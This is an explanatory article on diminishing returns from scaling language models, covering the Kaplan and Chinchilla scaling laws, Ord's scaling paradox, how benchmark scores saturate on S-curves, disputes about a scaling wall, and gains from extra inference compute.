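# Diminishing returns from scale in language models, and whether benchmark gains reflect broad progress

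## What does "diminishing returns from scale" mean?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (the unit of text it reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word), and it writes by picking one token after another. Much of the improvement in these models since 2020 has come from scale. Developers have made them larger, trained them on more text and, more recently, let them compute for longer before they answer. All of this takes more computation, and each further gain has usually required a multiple of the computation the last one took.

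"Diminishing returns from scale" usually refers to that pattern. People also use the phrase for a trend that has stopped, and for an investment that no longer pays, and much of the argument about it comes from people switching between these meanings. A related dispute is whether rising test scores mean that models are getting better at most things, or only at the kinds of thing that tests contain.

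### Basic terms

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and large models have many billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, the training data, and the developer repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The loss is the average error in these predictions, and lower is better. It is calculated as the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model. The developer pays for it once, however many people use the model afterwards.

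A later stage of training is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing small programs, software checks the results, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Developers use this to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. This working uses inference compute, the computation done each time someone uses the model on a task. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose essays have shaped much of this debate, therefore distinguishes two kinds of scaling in *How Well Does RL Scale?*: increasing the compute used for RL training and increasing the compute used for each answer.

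A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The best-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Newer benchmarks often test agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of agent as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, passes its commands to outside tools and feeds the results back. A common measure for agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

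### The laws of 2020 and 2022

The idea that returns to scale follow a formula goes back mainly to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss fell as a power of whichever resource was in short supply: parameters, data or compute. For compute, divided in the best way between model size and data, the fit was

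$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. The exponent is what matters, and it is tiny. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.05}$, which is 0.966, a fall of about 3.4%. To halve the loss, compute has to grow by a factor $k$ such that $k^{-0.05} = 1/2$. That gives $k = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. A million times the compute buys one halving. Kaplan and colleagues drew the conclusion themselves: because these are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale".

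They also saw that the line could not stay straight forever. Nobody can predict text perfectly, since a sentence can go on in many sensible ways, so some loss remains however good the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that floor into their formula. From more than 400 training runs at DeepMind they fitted the loss as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

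$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the floor, the unpredictability of text itself. The $N$ term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the $D$ term is the penalty for having trained it on a limited amount of text. Training compute is roughly $6ND$ operations, because each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and about four on the way back.

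A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a smaller model than DeepMind's existing Gopher, on more text with about the same compute.

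| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss slightly compared with Gopher's, but its additional training data lowers the loss by more. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%, even though the overall difference in loss looks trivial.

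Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later corrected these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published figure and fitted the same formula again, getting $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. One sign of the problem was an error range so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. Another was that the original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20, so the practical advice still holds. But they put Chinchilla about 0.16 above the floor instead of about 0.25, which leaves less to gain.

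Including the floor also changes the estimate of how much compute a halving takes. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, derived that when size and data grow together, the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute with exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. This exponent is 0.155 on the original constants and 0.178 on the revised ones, so halving the reducible part of the loss takes between about 50 and 90 times the compute. That is still a steep increase, but far less than a million times. Pearce and Song attribute Kaplan's much smaller exponent to small models, a parameter count that left out the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and a formula with no floor. Leaving out the floor can substantially change the fit by itself. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six models of the open Pythia family without it, the exponent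 changed by nearly a factor of two and the error of the fit by nearly a factor of ten.

These curves are fitted to measurements and don't hold universally. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the power law as the middle of a longer curve, between a plateau where the model has seen too little data to do better than a best guess and the floor at the other end. The exponent applies to one family of models over the range measured, and a new training method or kind of text can change both the exponent and the floor.

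### Three claims under one phrase

In its weakest sense, "diminishing returns" means that each additional unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. This is true of every power law in which loss falls with compute, whatever the exponent. Under Kaplan's formula, the gain from one more operation is proportional to $C^{-1.05}$, so after a tenfold increase in compute, the next operation reduces the loss by about an eleventh as much. Returns diminish faster on this measure when the scaling law is better. If the loss halved with every doubling of compute, which is far faster than it falls now, a tenfold increase would cut the gain from the next operation a hundredfold, because so little loss would remain. Diminishing returns in this sense are therefore expected, and are not evidence of whether scaling is going well.

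A much stronger claim is that a developer's results have fallen below the curve, meaning that the loss improved less than the formula predicted for the compute spent. Testing this requires the formula, the compute and the resulting loss. OpenAI published such a test for GPT-4, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). The company fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code, so returns had diminished up to GPT-4 as the formula predicted.

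The two claims became confused in November 2024, when Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes and that three leading developers were seeing diminishing returns. In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the economist Scott Sumner cited this to support his view that more data must teach a model less and less, much as a tenth economics textbook teaches less than the first. The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered in the comments: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Gwern argued that if the rumours meant anything, they meant something had gone wrong beyond the predicted decline, and that they were too vague to show what. Several explanations would fit a disappointing result, and only some would mean the trend had broken. The training run might have failed, or the model might have learned less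 than the formula implied. It might have had only ten times GPT-4's compute, where earlier generations had increased compute about a hundredfold, in which case a modest gain was to be expected. It might have predicted text as well as forecast without improving on benchmarks, or its benchmark scores might have risen without impressing users.

The third claim is economic, that the next gain costs more than it is worth. The loss curve doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to test this claim. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord says he is neutral on whether the official scaling laws will continue to hold, but expects scaling to stop working as a practical strategy either way, because the inputs cannot keep growing exponentially. Conversely, a developer whose results fall short of the curve may still make money if the shortfall is small and the product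 sells.

Cost estimates based on a scaling curve also go out of date. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, projected that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the pass rate for AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%, that $1 billion would raise it to about 80%, and that $1 trillion would raise it to only 90%. Record scores had already passed those figures when the centre published them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models than the one the curve described.

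### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

Most evidence about scale appears on charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Ord wrote Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) because he thought people were misreading these charts. Readers know logarithmic scales mainly from charts such as Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential growth. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that scale must grow exponentially to produce steady gains.

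Suppose a hypothetical model scores 20% with a budget of $1 per task, 50% with $10 and 80% with $100. Plotted against the logarithm of cost, these scores form a straight line. But the first 30-point gain costs an extra $9 per task, and the second costs an extra $90. The line also can't continue indefinitely, because no model can score above 100%. Over a wide enough range, the curve is usually S-shaped, flat at both ends and straight in the middle.

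Comparing two models' lines also requires care. If the new model's line lies to the left of the old one, the new model needs less compute for the same score, by a constant factor. Ord regards that as useful but unremarkable when the compute required grows exponentially. A steeper line is a better sign, since each further point takes a smaller multiple of compute, and so is an S-curve that levels off at a higher score. When two models were never run with the same amount of compute, the chart may not show which is better. Ord's example is OpenAI's o3, which scored far above its predecessor o1 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI in December 2024. The lower-compute setting of o3 used more than ten times the inference compute of the lowest o1 setting, and the higher one used more than a thousand times as much. The higher setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one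 for about $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for that benchmark. Some of the gain surely came from a better model, but nobody could tell from the chart how much.

Charts of loss usually have logarithmic scales on both axes, so a power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. But chart software stretches each axis to fill the frame, which changes how steep the line looks on the page. The line in Kaplan's compute chart appears to fall steeply, even though the horizontal axis covers many powers of ten and the vertical axis covers only about half of one.

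### Ord's scaling paradox

Ord starts from that chart in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and rearranges Kaplan's formula to show that the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. Computer scientists tend to give up on methods whose compute needs grow far more slowly than that. Training compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and in most fields an approach that needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would count as failing. Ord thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem, because they cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year, on the estimate he uses, but leave the exponent unchanged. The paradox is that AI progress over the same years was startling, and the people closest to it took these same curves as grounds for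 spending more.

The choice of measure explains part of this. Ord told 80,000 Hours in an interview that each further halving of the error needs a million times more compute. That cannot be right if the loss has a floor. The halving he takes from Kaplan's chart runs from a loss of 6 to 3. The next would end at 1.5, which is below Kaplan and colleagues' own rough guess at the floor, about 1.7. Compute can reduce only the part of the loss above the floor, and that part halves with every 50- to 90-fold increase in compute. Ord's 70-fold steps fall within that range, so by this arithmetic each GPT generation removed about half of the avoidable error left by the previous one. This helps explain the visible leaps between generations.

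Hoffmann's curve flattens on logarithmic axes, where a power law would stay straight. Ord takes this to mean that scaling is even worse than Kaplan thought, which is correct for total loss. But a floor on the loss produces the same bend even while the avoidable part keeps shrinking at a steady rate.

One divided by the loss is also a strange definition of accuracy. The loss is a logarithm, so a fall from 6 to 3 means that the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 0.25% to about 5%, a factor of 20. Small differences also compound over a passage. Lowering the loss by 0.05 per token, roughly the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in the table, raises the probability of a typical 100-token passage about 150-fold. This doesn't reduce the compute required, but it explains how people can notice a change in the second decimal place of the loss.

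Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point in 2020 with a thought experiment. Adding random tokens to every text raises the measured loss by a constant that no model can remove. This makes percentage improvements look smaller, though the models are just as good. The researchers suggested that distance from the lowest achievable loss is a better measure, and that even a small decrease in that distance might bring a large gain in quality. They compared the loss to economic growth, a smooth total that doesn't show which inventions contributed to it.

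Ord himself gives the larger reply, which is that the technical measures scale badly with resources but the practical effects may scale much better. If a somewhat more accurate model can do a job that its predecessor could not, a small reduction in loss opens a new market. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, goes further in *Three Observations* (2025). He accepts that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but holds that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence is "super-exponential". He presents this as an observation but gives no measurement, and he raises money on the strength of the claim.

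By Kaplan's exponent, Ord's accuracy grows as $C^{0.05}$, where $C$ is compute. If value grows as some power $m$ of accuracy, then it grows as $C^{0.05m}$ and outpaces spending only if $m$ is above 20. With a smaller $m$, scaling can still be profitable for a while if the value is large enough to begin with, but each further dollar brings in less than the last. In early 2026 OpenAI published figures in which its compute and revenue each roughly tripled every year, which would put $m$ almost exactly at 20. Ord doubts that more compute caused the revenue. In his exchange with Tremlett and readers, he argues that such a close match would be a coincidence, given how many steps separate a training run from a sale, and that growing revenue more likely determined how much compute the company could afford. He seems right that a few years of matching growth are not enough to determine which explanation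 is correct.

Pretraining lowers the error on text of every kind, whereas RL improves the abilities that can be checked automatically and that companies care enough about to train. Ord therefore thinks benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to how models do on everything else, a problem that the loss curves of 2020 and 2022 could not have shown. If he is right, some of the usefulness that was supposed to justify the cost may be narrower than the scores suggest.

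## How do benchmark scores change as models get larger?

The formulas for loss do not directly give the number of questions a model will answer correctly. Benchmark scores usually form an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. The curve is flat at the bottom because the smallest models do no better than guessing, and flat at the top because the best models already answer almost every question correctly.

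### Why a steady gain looks like a slowdown

Log-odds make this shape easier to work with. A model that answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly has odds of $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A score of 50% gives log-odds of 0. Log-odds have no maximum, so they can keep rising at a steady rate even as the score approaches 100%. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 1 to a model's log-odds, which multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

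| Log-odds | Score | Points gained | Questions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 2% |

The underlying improvement in this example is steady, yet the fourth tenfold increase adds 3 points to the score, compared with 23 for the first. The error rate still falls by about three-fifths with each of the last two increases. This matters most in tasks with many steps. If a task has twenty independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets 88% of steps right finishes the task 8% of the time. At 95% it finishes 38% of the time, and at 98% it finishes 70%.

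The curve is as flat at the bottom as at the top. Raising the log-odds from −4 to −3 lifts the score only from 2% to 5%, so scores on a new, very hard benchmark can barely move while models get steadily closer to solving it. On real multiple-choice tests with four options, guessing yields 25%, so the S-curve starts there. Mistakes in the answer key can keep the maximum score below 100%. A benchmark also mixes easy and hard questions, each with its own S-curve, so the average score usually rises more gradually than the score on any single question.

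### Predicting scores from training compute

Whether real scores follow such a curve closely enough to forecast is an empirical matter. Earlier methods worked in two stages, predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the middle stage. At Apple they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens, and scored the models on twelve benchmarks of science questions, common sense, trivia, school mathematics and programming. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held at 20, the scores fitted

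$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

Whenever compute grows by the factor that halves the right-hand side of the formula, the new score is the square root of the old one. With repeated increases of this size, a score of 6% rises to 25%, then 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. This curve is also S-shaped, but it is lopsided, and steepest at 37% instead of 50%. Near the top, the share of wrong answers falls roughly as a power of compute, much as the avoidable part of the loss does.

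To test the law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of at most $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points and two versions of the two-stage method by 4.4 and 4.7, because errors in the first stage carried over into the second. These forecasts are good, but they cover a much smaller increase than the 70-fold jump between GPT generations, and the models were only pretrained. The researchers also left out runs that scored within 5 points of guessing. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so each curve applies to a particular mix of training data.

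People mostly use models that have had further training, called post-training, which can change scores a great deal. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated how well a model could score after post-training, given its pretraining compute. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 of their own. For each benchmark, they fitted a "capability boundary", an S-curve in log compute that 98% of models should fall below. The table gives its value at $10^{24}$ FLOP, a little under twice the compute used to train Chinchilla.

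| Benchmark | Content | Boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Some early rise |
| BBH | Mixed hard reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder successor to MMLU | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

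"Stable" means that a boundary fitted to one period's models also worked for the next period's, over four periods ending in March 2025. On those four benchmarks, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This shows that new models seldom exceeded the boundary, but it doesn't rule out a boundary that was too high, since one far above every model would have 100% below it and still pass. Zhang and colleagues also used an error measure that penalises a boundary for being too high, and that stayed stable as well. Models released up to March 2026 mostly remained under the old curves, again with mathematics as the main exception.

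At a fixed amount of pretraining, the best attainable score on several knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed, while the best score in mathematics kept rising. Post-training may explain the difference. Models straight out of pretraining already come close to the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro but fall well below it in mathematics and instruction-following, so post-training has much more room to improve scores in those two areas.

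### When scores do not follow the curve

Scores on a given test may not follow a smooth curve, even when a curve through the best models or through twelve well-chosen benchmarks is smooth. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often the score was a simple function of the loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped late, fluctuated or showed no trend.

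Conclusions about scaling can depend on details of the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues used a test of conversational question answering to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The collection that looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on the same ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's results rose and fell while the other's followed a clean scaling law, even though the groups shared several training collections.

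Lourie and colleagues' findings conflict with the Apple results less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after transforming the loss, and they counted a late, S-shaped jump as a failure. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an S-curve, kept one training recipe throughout and discarded runs near chance, where scores are mostly noise. Some apparent failures also come from looking at too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's models but a visible one in the other's, which covered a wider range. But if better models reliably do worse on a task, fitting a different curve doesn't change that. Developers have to establish that scaling is predictable for each test and recipe before relying on it.

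Averages can also hide questions on which larger models do worse. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems out of 1,485, or 7.7%, on which models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of 70 billion or more, by 28 points on average. Selecting problems that the small models won inflates that gap, because some of the wins will be luck. But larger models also tended to do worse on these problems than smaller models from the same family, so differences between developers can't explain the whole gap.

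Lourie and colleagues recount that Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities in 2022. On some tasks, models below a certain size performed at about chance, and larger ones then improved sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of scoring rule could produce the jump. Suppose a task requires ten tokens in a row to be correct and gives no partial credit. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time scores about 3%, while one at 90% scores 35% and one at 99% scores 90%. The score can therefore jump even when accuracy on each token improves gradually. Changing the scoring rule smooths out some of the reported jumps but not all of them, which partly supports Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation.

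### Is there a scaling wall?

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) plots MMLU-Pro scores against training compute and concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 points. In its chart, the curve reaches 90% at about $10^{25}$ FLOP and levels off near 95%. Shukla takes this flattening at the top of the S-curve as a sign that scale alone will not lead to artificial general intelligence.

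According to the essay's more detailed figures, the curve's slope is about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at $10^{25}$ FLOP, about 3 at $10^{26}$ and less than 1 beyond $10^{27}$. The headline figure of 1 to 2 points therefore applies only to the far end of the curve, where hardly any points are left to gain.

The test's maximum score is enough to account for almost all of the decline in slope from 12 points per tenfold increase in compute to 3 and then to less than 1. Scores would flatten in nearly the same way even if the model's ability kept improving at a steady rate. At a score of 90%, a slope of 12 points equals a gain of 1.33 in log-odds per tenfold increase. Suppose the log-odds keep rising at that rate and the maximum is 100%. Ten times the compute would then raise the score to 97%, where the slope is 3.7 points, and another tenfold increase would raise it to 99%, where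 the slope is 1.0. If errors in the answer key put the real maximum nearer 95%, the test would make scores flatten even sooner.

The curve has little support. Shukla chose a sigmoid, which must flatten, and fit it to two models, Llama 3 70B at about $10^{24}$ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about $10^{25}$. Anthropic has not published Claude's training compute. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the $6ND$ rule comes to $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That correction alone would shrink the difference in compute between the two models from tenfold to less than twofold. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann's formula 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the one for compute is about 0.155. The essay shows that MMLU-Pro has little room left to measure improvement in the best models, but it cannot show that they have stopped improving.

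### Measuring ability without a ceiling

Percentage scores have a ceiling, which can hide differences between the strongest models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) replaces them with open-ended ability scales for 18 kinds of demand that a task can make. These scales show gains among the strongest models even on benchmarks where their percentage scores had bunched together. But in both model families tested, the step from the second-largest model to the largest still brought smaller gains than earlier steps on nearly every scale. This is better evidence of real tapering than a flattening percentage score, though it comes from only two families, and in one of them the last step was small, from 14 to 32 billion parameters.

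Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, avoided the ceiling by making the problems longer. They tested five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The models added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, decided whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, and looked up an item in a list. Problems ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 random problems at each size, so no model could have memorised the answers.

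Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with problem size. Leaving aside lucky guesses and slips on very short problems, the chance of solving a problem with $n$ items was about

$$p(n) = e^{-n/\nu}$$

where $\nu$ is the length at which accuracy has dropped to 37%. A larger $\nu$ means that the model copes with longer problems. For addition, $\nu$ rose from 26 numbers in the smallest model to 364 in the largest. Across the family it grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a 95% range of 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the parameters therefore made the manageable sums about 1.6 times longer. The exponent was below 1 on the other three tasks as well.

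Laber and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, since each added parameter contributes less than the one before. The return is still much better than the loss curves might suggest. Ability here grows by a constant factor with every doubling in parameters, and the fit shows no levelling off. The same growth would look quite different on benchmarks with different problems. By the simplified formula, going from the smallest model to the largest raises accuracy from 68% to 97% on sums of 10 numbers, from 2% to 76% on sums of 100, and from zero to 25% on sums of 500.

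Among correct answers, the number of tokens grew with the length of the problem but did not fall systematically with model size. Since a model's compute per token is roughly proportional to its parameters, the 70-billion-parameter model used about 47 times as much compute as the smallest one on an answer of the same length, and could handle sums about 14 times as long. The token estimate is imprecise. On the look-up task, the 95% range runs from the largest model using less than a third of the smallest one's tokens to using more than twice as many. Counting only correct answers may also make the small models look more efficient than they are, because they tend to succeed on problems that need less working. The models also differ in more than size, because DeepSeek built the largest on Meta's Llama and the others on Alibaba's Qwen.

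When a task allows repeated attempts, a stronger model can use fewer tokens because it fails less often. *LARK* (2026) studies models that had to prove small programs for graphics chips correct, with a proof checker returning errors after each attempt. The table shows results for three models by their active parameters, which are the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | Programs proved | Input tokens per proof |
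|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 25% | 1,617 million |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 billion | 54% | 2,170 million |
| GLM 5.3 | 40 billion | 79% | 466 million |

These counts include tokens spent on failed attempts, which Laber and colleagues left out. The models also come from two developers and differ in more than size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of parameter count. A proof cost $73 with GLM 5.3, which used fewer tokens, and $39 with the DeepSeek model, whose tokens are cheaper.

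### Does size predict performance at all?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks people overestimate how much size improves a model. She gives examples in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which argues against laws that single out models by the compute used to train them. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored well below Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, more and more models above 13 billion parameters scored lower than the best model below that size. Hooker attributes the smaller models' results to cleaner data and better training methods, and she returns to the subject in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*.

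But scale also includes the amount of training data. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, more than Chinchilla needed with almost nine times the parameters. The Falcon example still holds when models are compared by compute, because Falcon's 3.5 trillion training tokens imply about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B used. The leaderboard count is weaker evidence because it compares the best small model to date with every large model, including poor ones, and the best score to date can only go up.

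Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between the best models of each size. By the end of their data, the top models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on the hardest MATH problems but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro. They conclude that small models have nearly caught up in mathematics, while knowledge still depends on size. But size may matter at least as much for mathematics, where scores near 100% leave little room for improvement. In their fit, size had a larger effect on log-odds in mathematics (0.76 per unit of log parameters) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). If the logarithms are natural, a tenfold increase in size would raise scores from 94% to about 99% in mathematics and from 52% to about 76% on MMLU-Pro.

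Independent research supports Hooker's point about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of each year's public training recipe and public text collection. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their runs used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, far less than commercial models use. Returns from compute still diminish when the method is better. Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the compute. As Magic raised compute from about $10^{21}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP using its own recipe, the loss on unseen research papers fell from 0.527 to 0.463, 0.407 and then 0.383 bits per byte. Hooker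 is right that size is a poor guide when models differ in data and method, but when those are held fixed, more compute still helps, though by less each time.

### What happened to the largest training runs?

Researchers can rarely study the largest models this way, because the developers keep the details private. The 2024 reports of Orion's disappointing results came from anonymous employees, who told reporters that the model was already on a par with GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found it disappointing and that headlines declared scaling dead. xAI's Grok 4 gave sceptics another example. The research group Epoch AI lists it as the largest known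 training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but Transformer found that its very large pretraining had given it no marked lead over smaller models.

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, outperformed GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute. Epoch AI attributed this to new post-training methods, which gave better results for the money but were probably not yet mature enough to use at GPT-4.5's scale. It expected the following model to be larger again. Limits on computing capacity also explained part of the delay in building larger models. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a hundredfold larger model every two years was unrealistic because it would require ten times more computing capacity each year. One every three years might be feasible, since it would require about five times more each year.

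In 2026 OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, its biggest training run to date, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November OpenAI published the loss that 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 had reached by the end of pretraining, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

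In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the data as confirmation that pretraining had never hit a plateau and welcomed them as rare openness from a closed laboratory. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offered a less dramatic explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity all at once. The steep section would then be a temporary catch-up, and gw criticised METR for omitting this possibility.

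The catch-up explanation fits the timing, and it would also explain Orion as one company's runs going wrong while the underlying trend continued. But the chart plots loss against release date, not compute, so it cannot show whether the new models fall on, above or below the old scaling curve. It also covers only code. The figures do rule out the strongest claim of 2024, that more pretraining could not improve models any further.

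Scores can also rise without a lower pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. That training also taught o3 to work at length before answering, so part of its lead came from extra computation at the time of answering, which a chart of pretraining would not include.

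## How much do scores rise when a model may compute for longer?

Extra inference compute can raise a model's score without changing its parameters, because the model can work on a problem for longer, check the result and start again. The gain varies enormously between tasks and depends heavily on whether the model or its user can find out which answer is right.

### Ways to spend inference compute

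The most direct way to have a model compute for longer is to let it write out more working before it answers. Later steps can then use the intermediate results it has written down. Developers train reasoning models to write longer working, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of the training.

A model can also attempt the same problem several times from scratch, after which a person or program chooses among the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

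$$1-(1-p)^k$$

because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all of them fail. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and twenty give 88%. Returns diminish here too: the first attempt adds 10 points and the tenth adds about 4.

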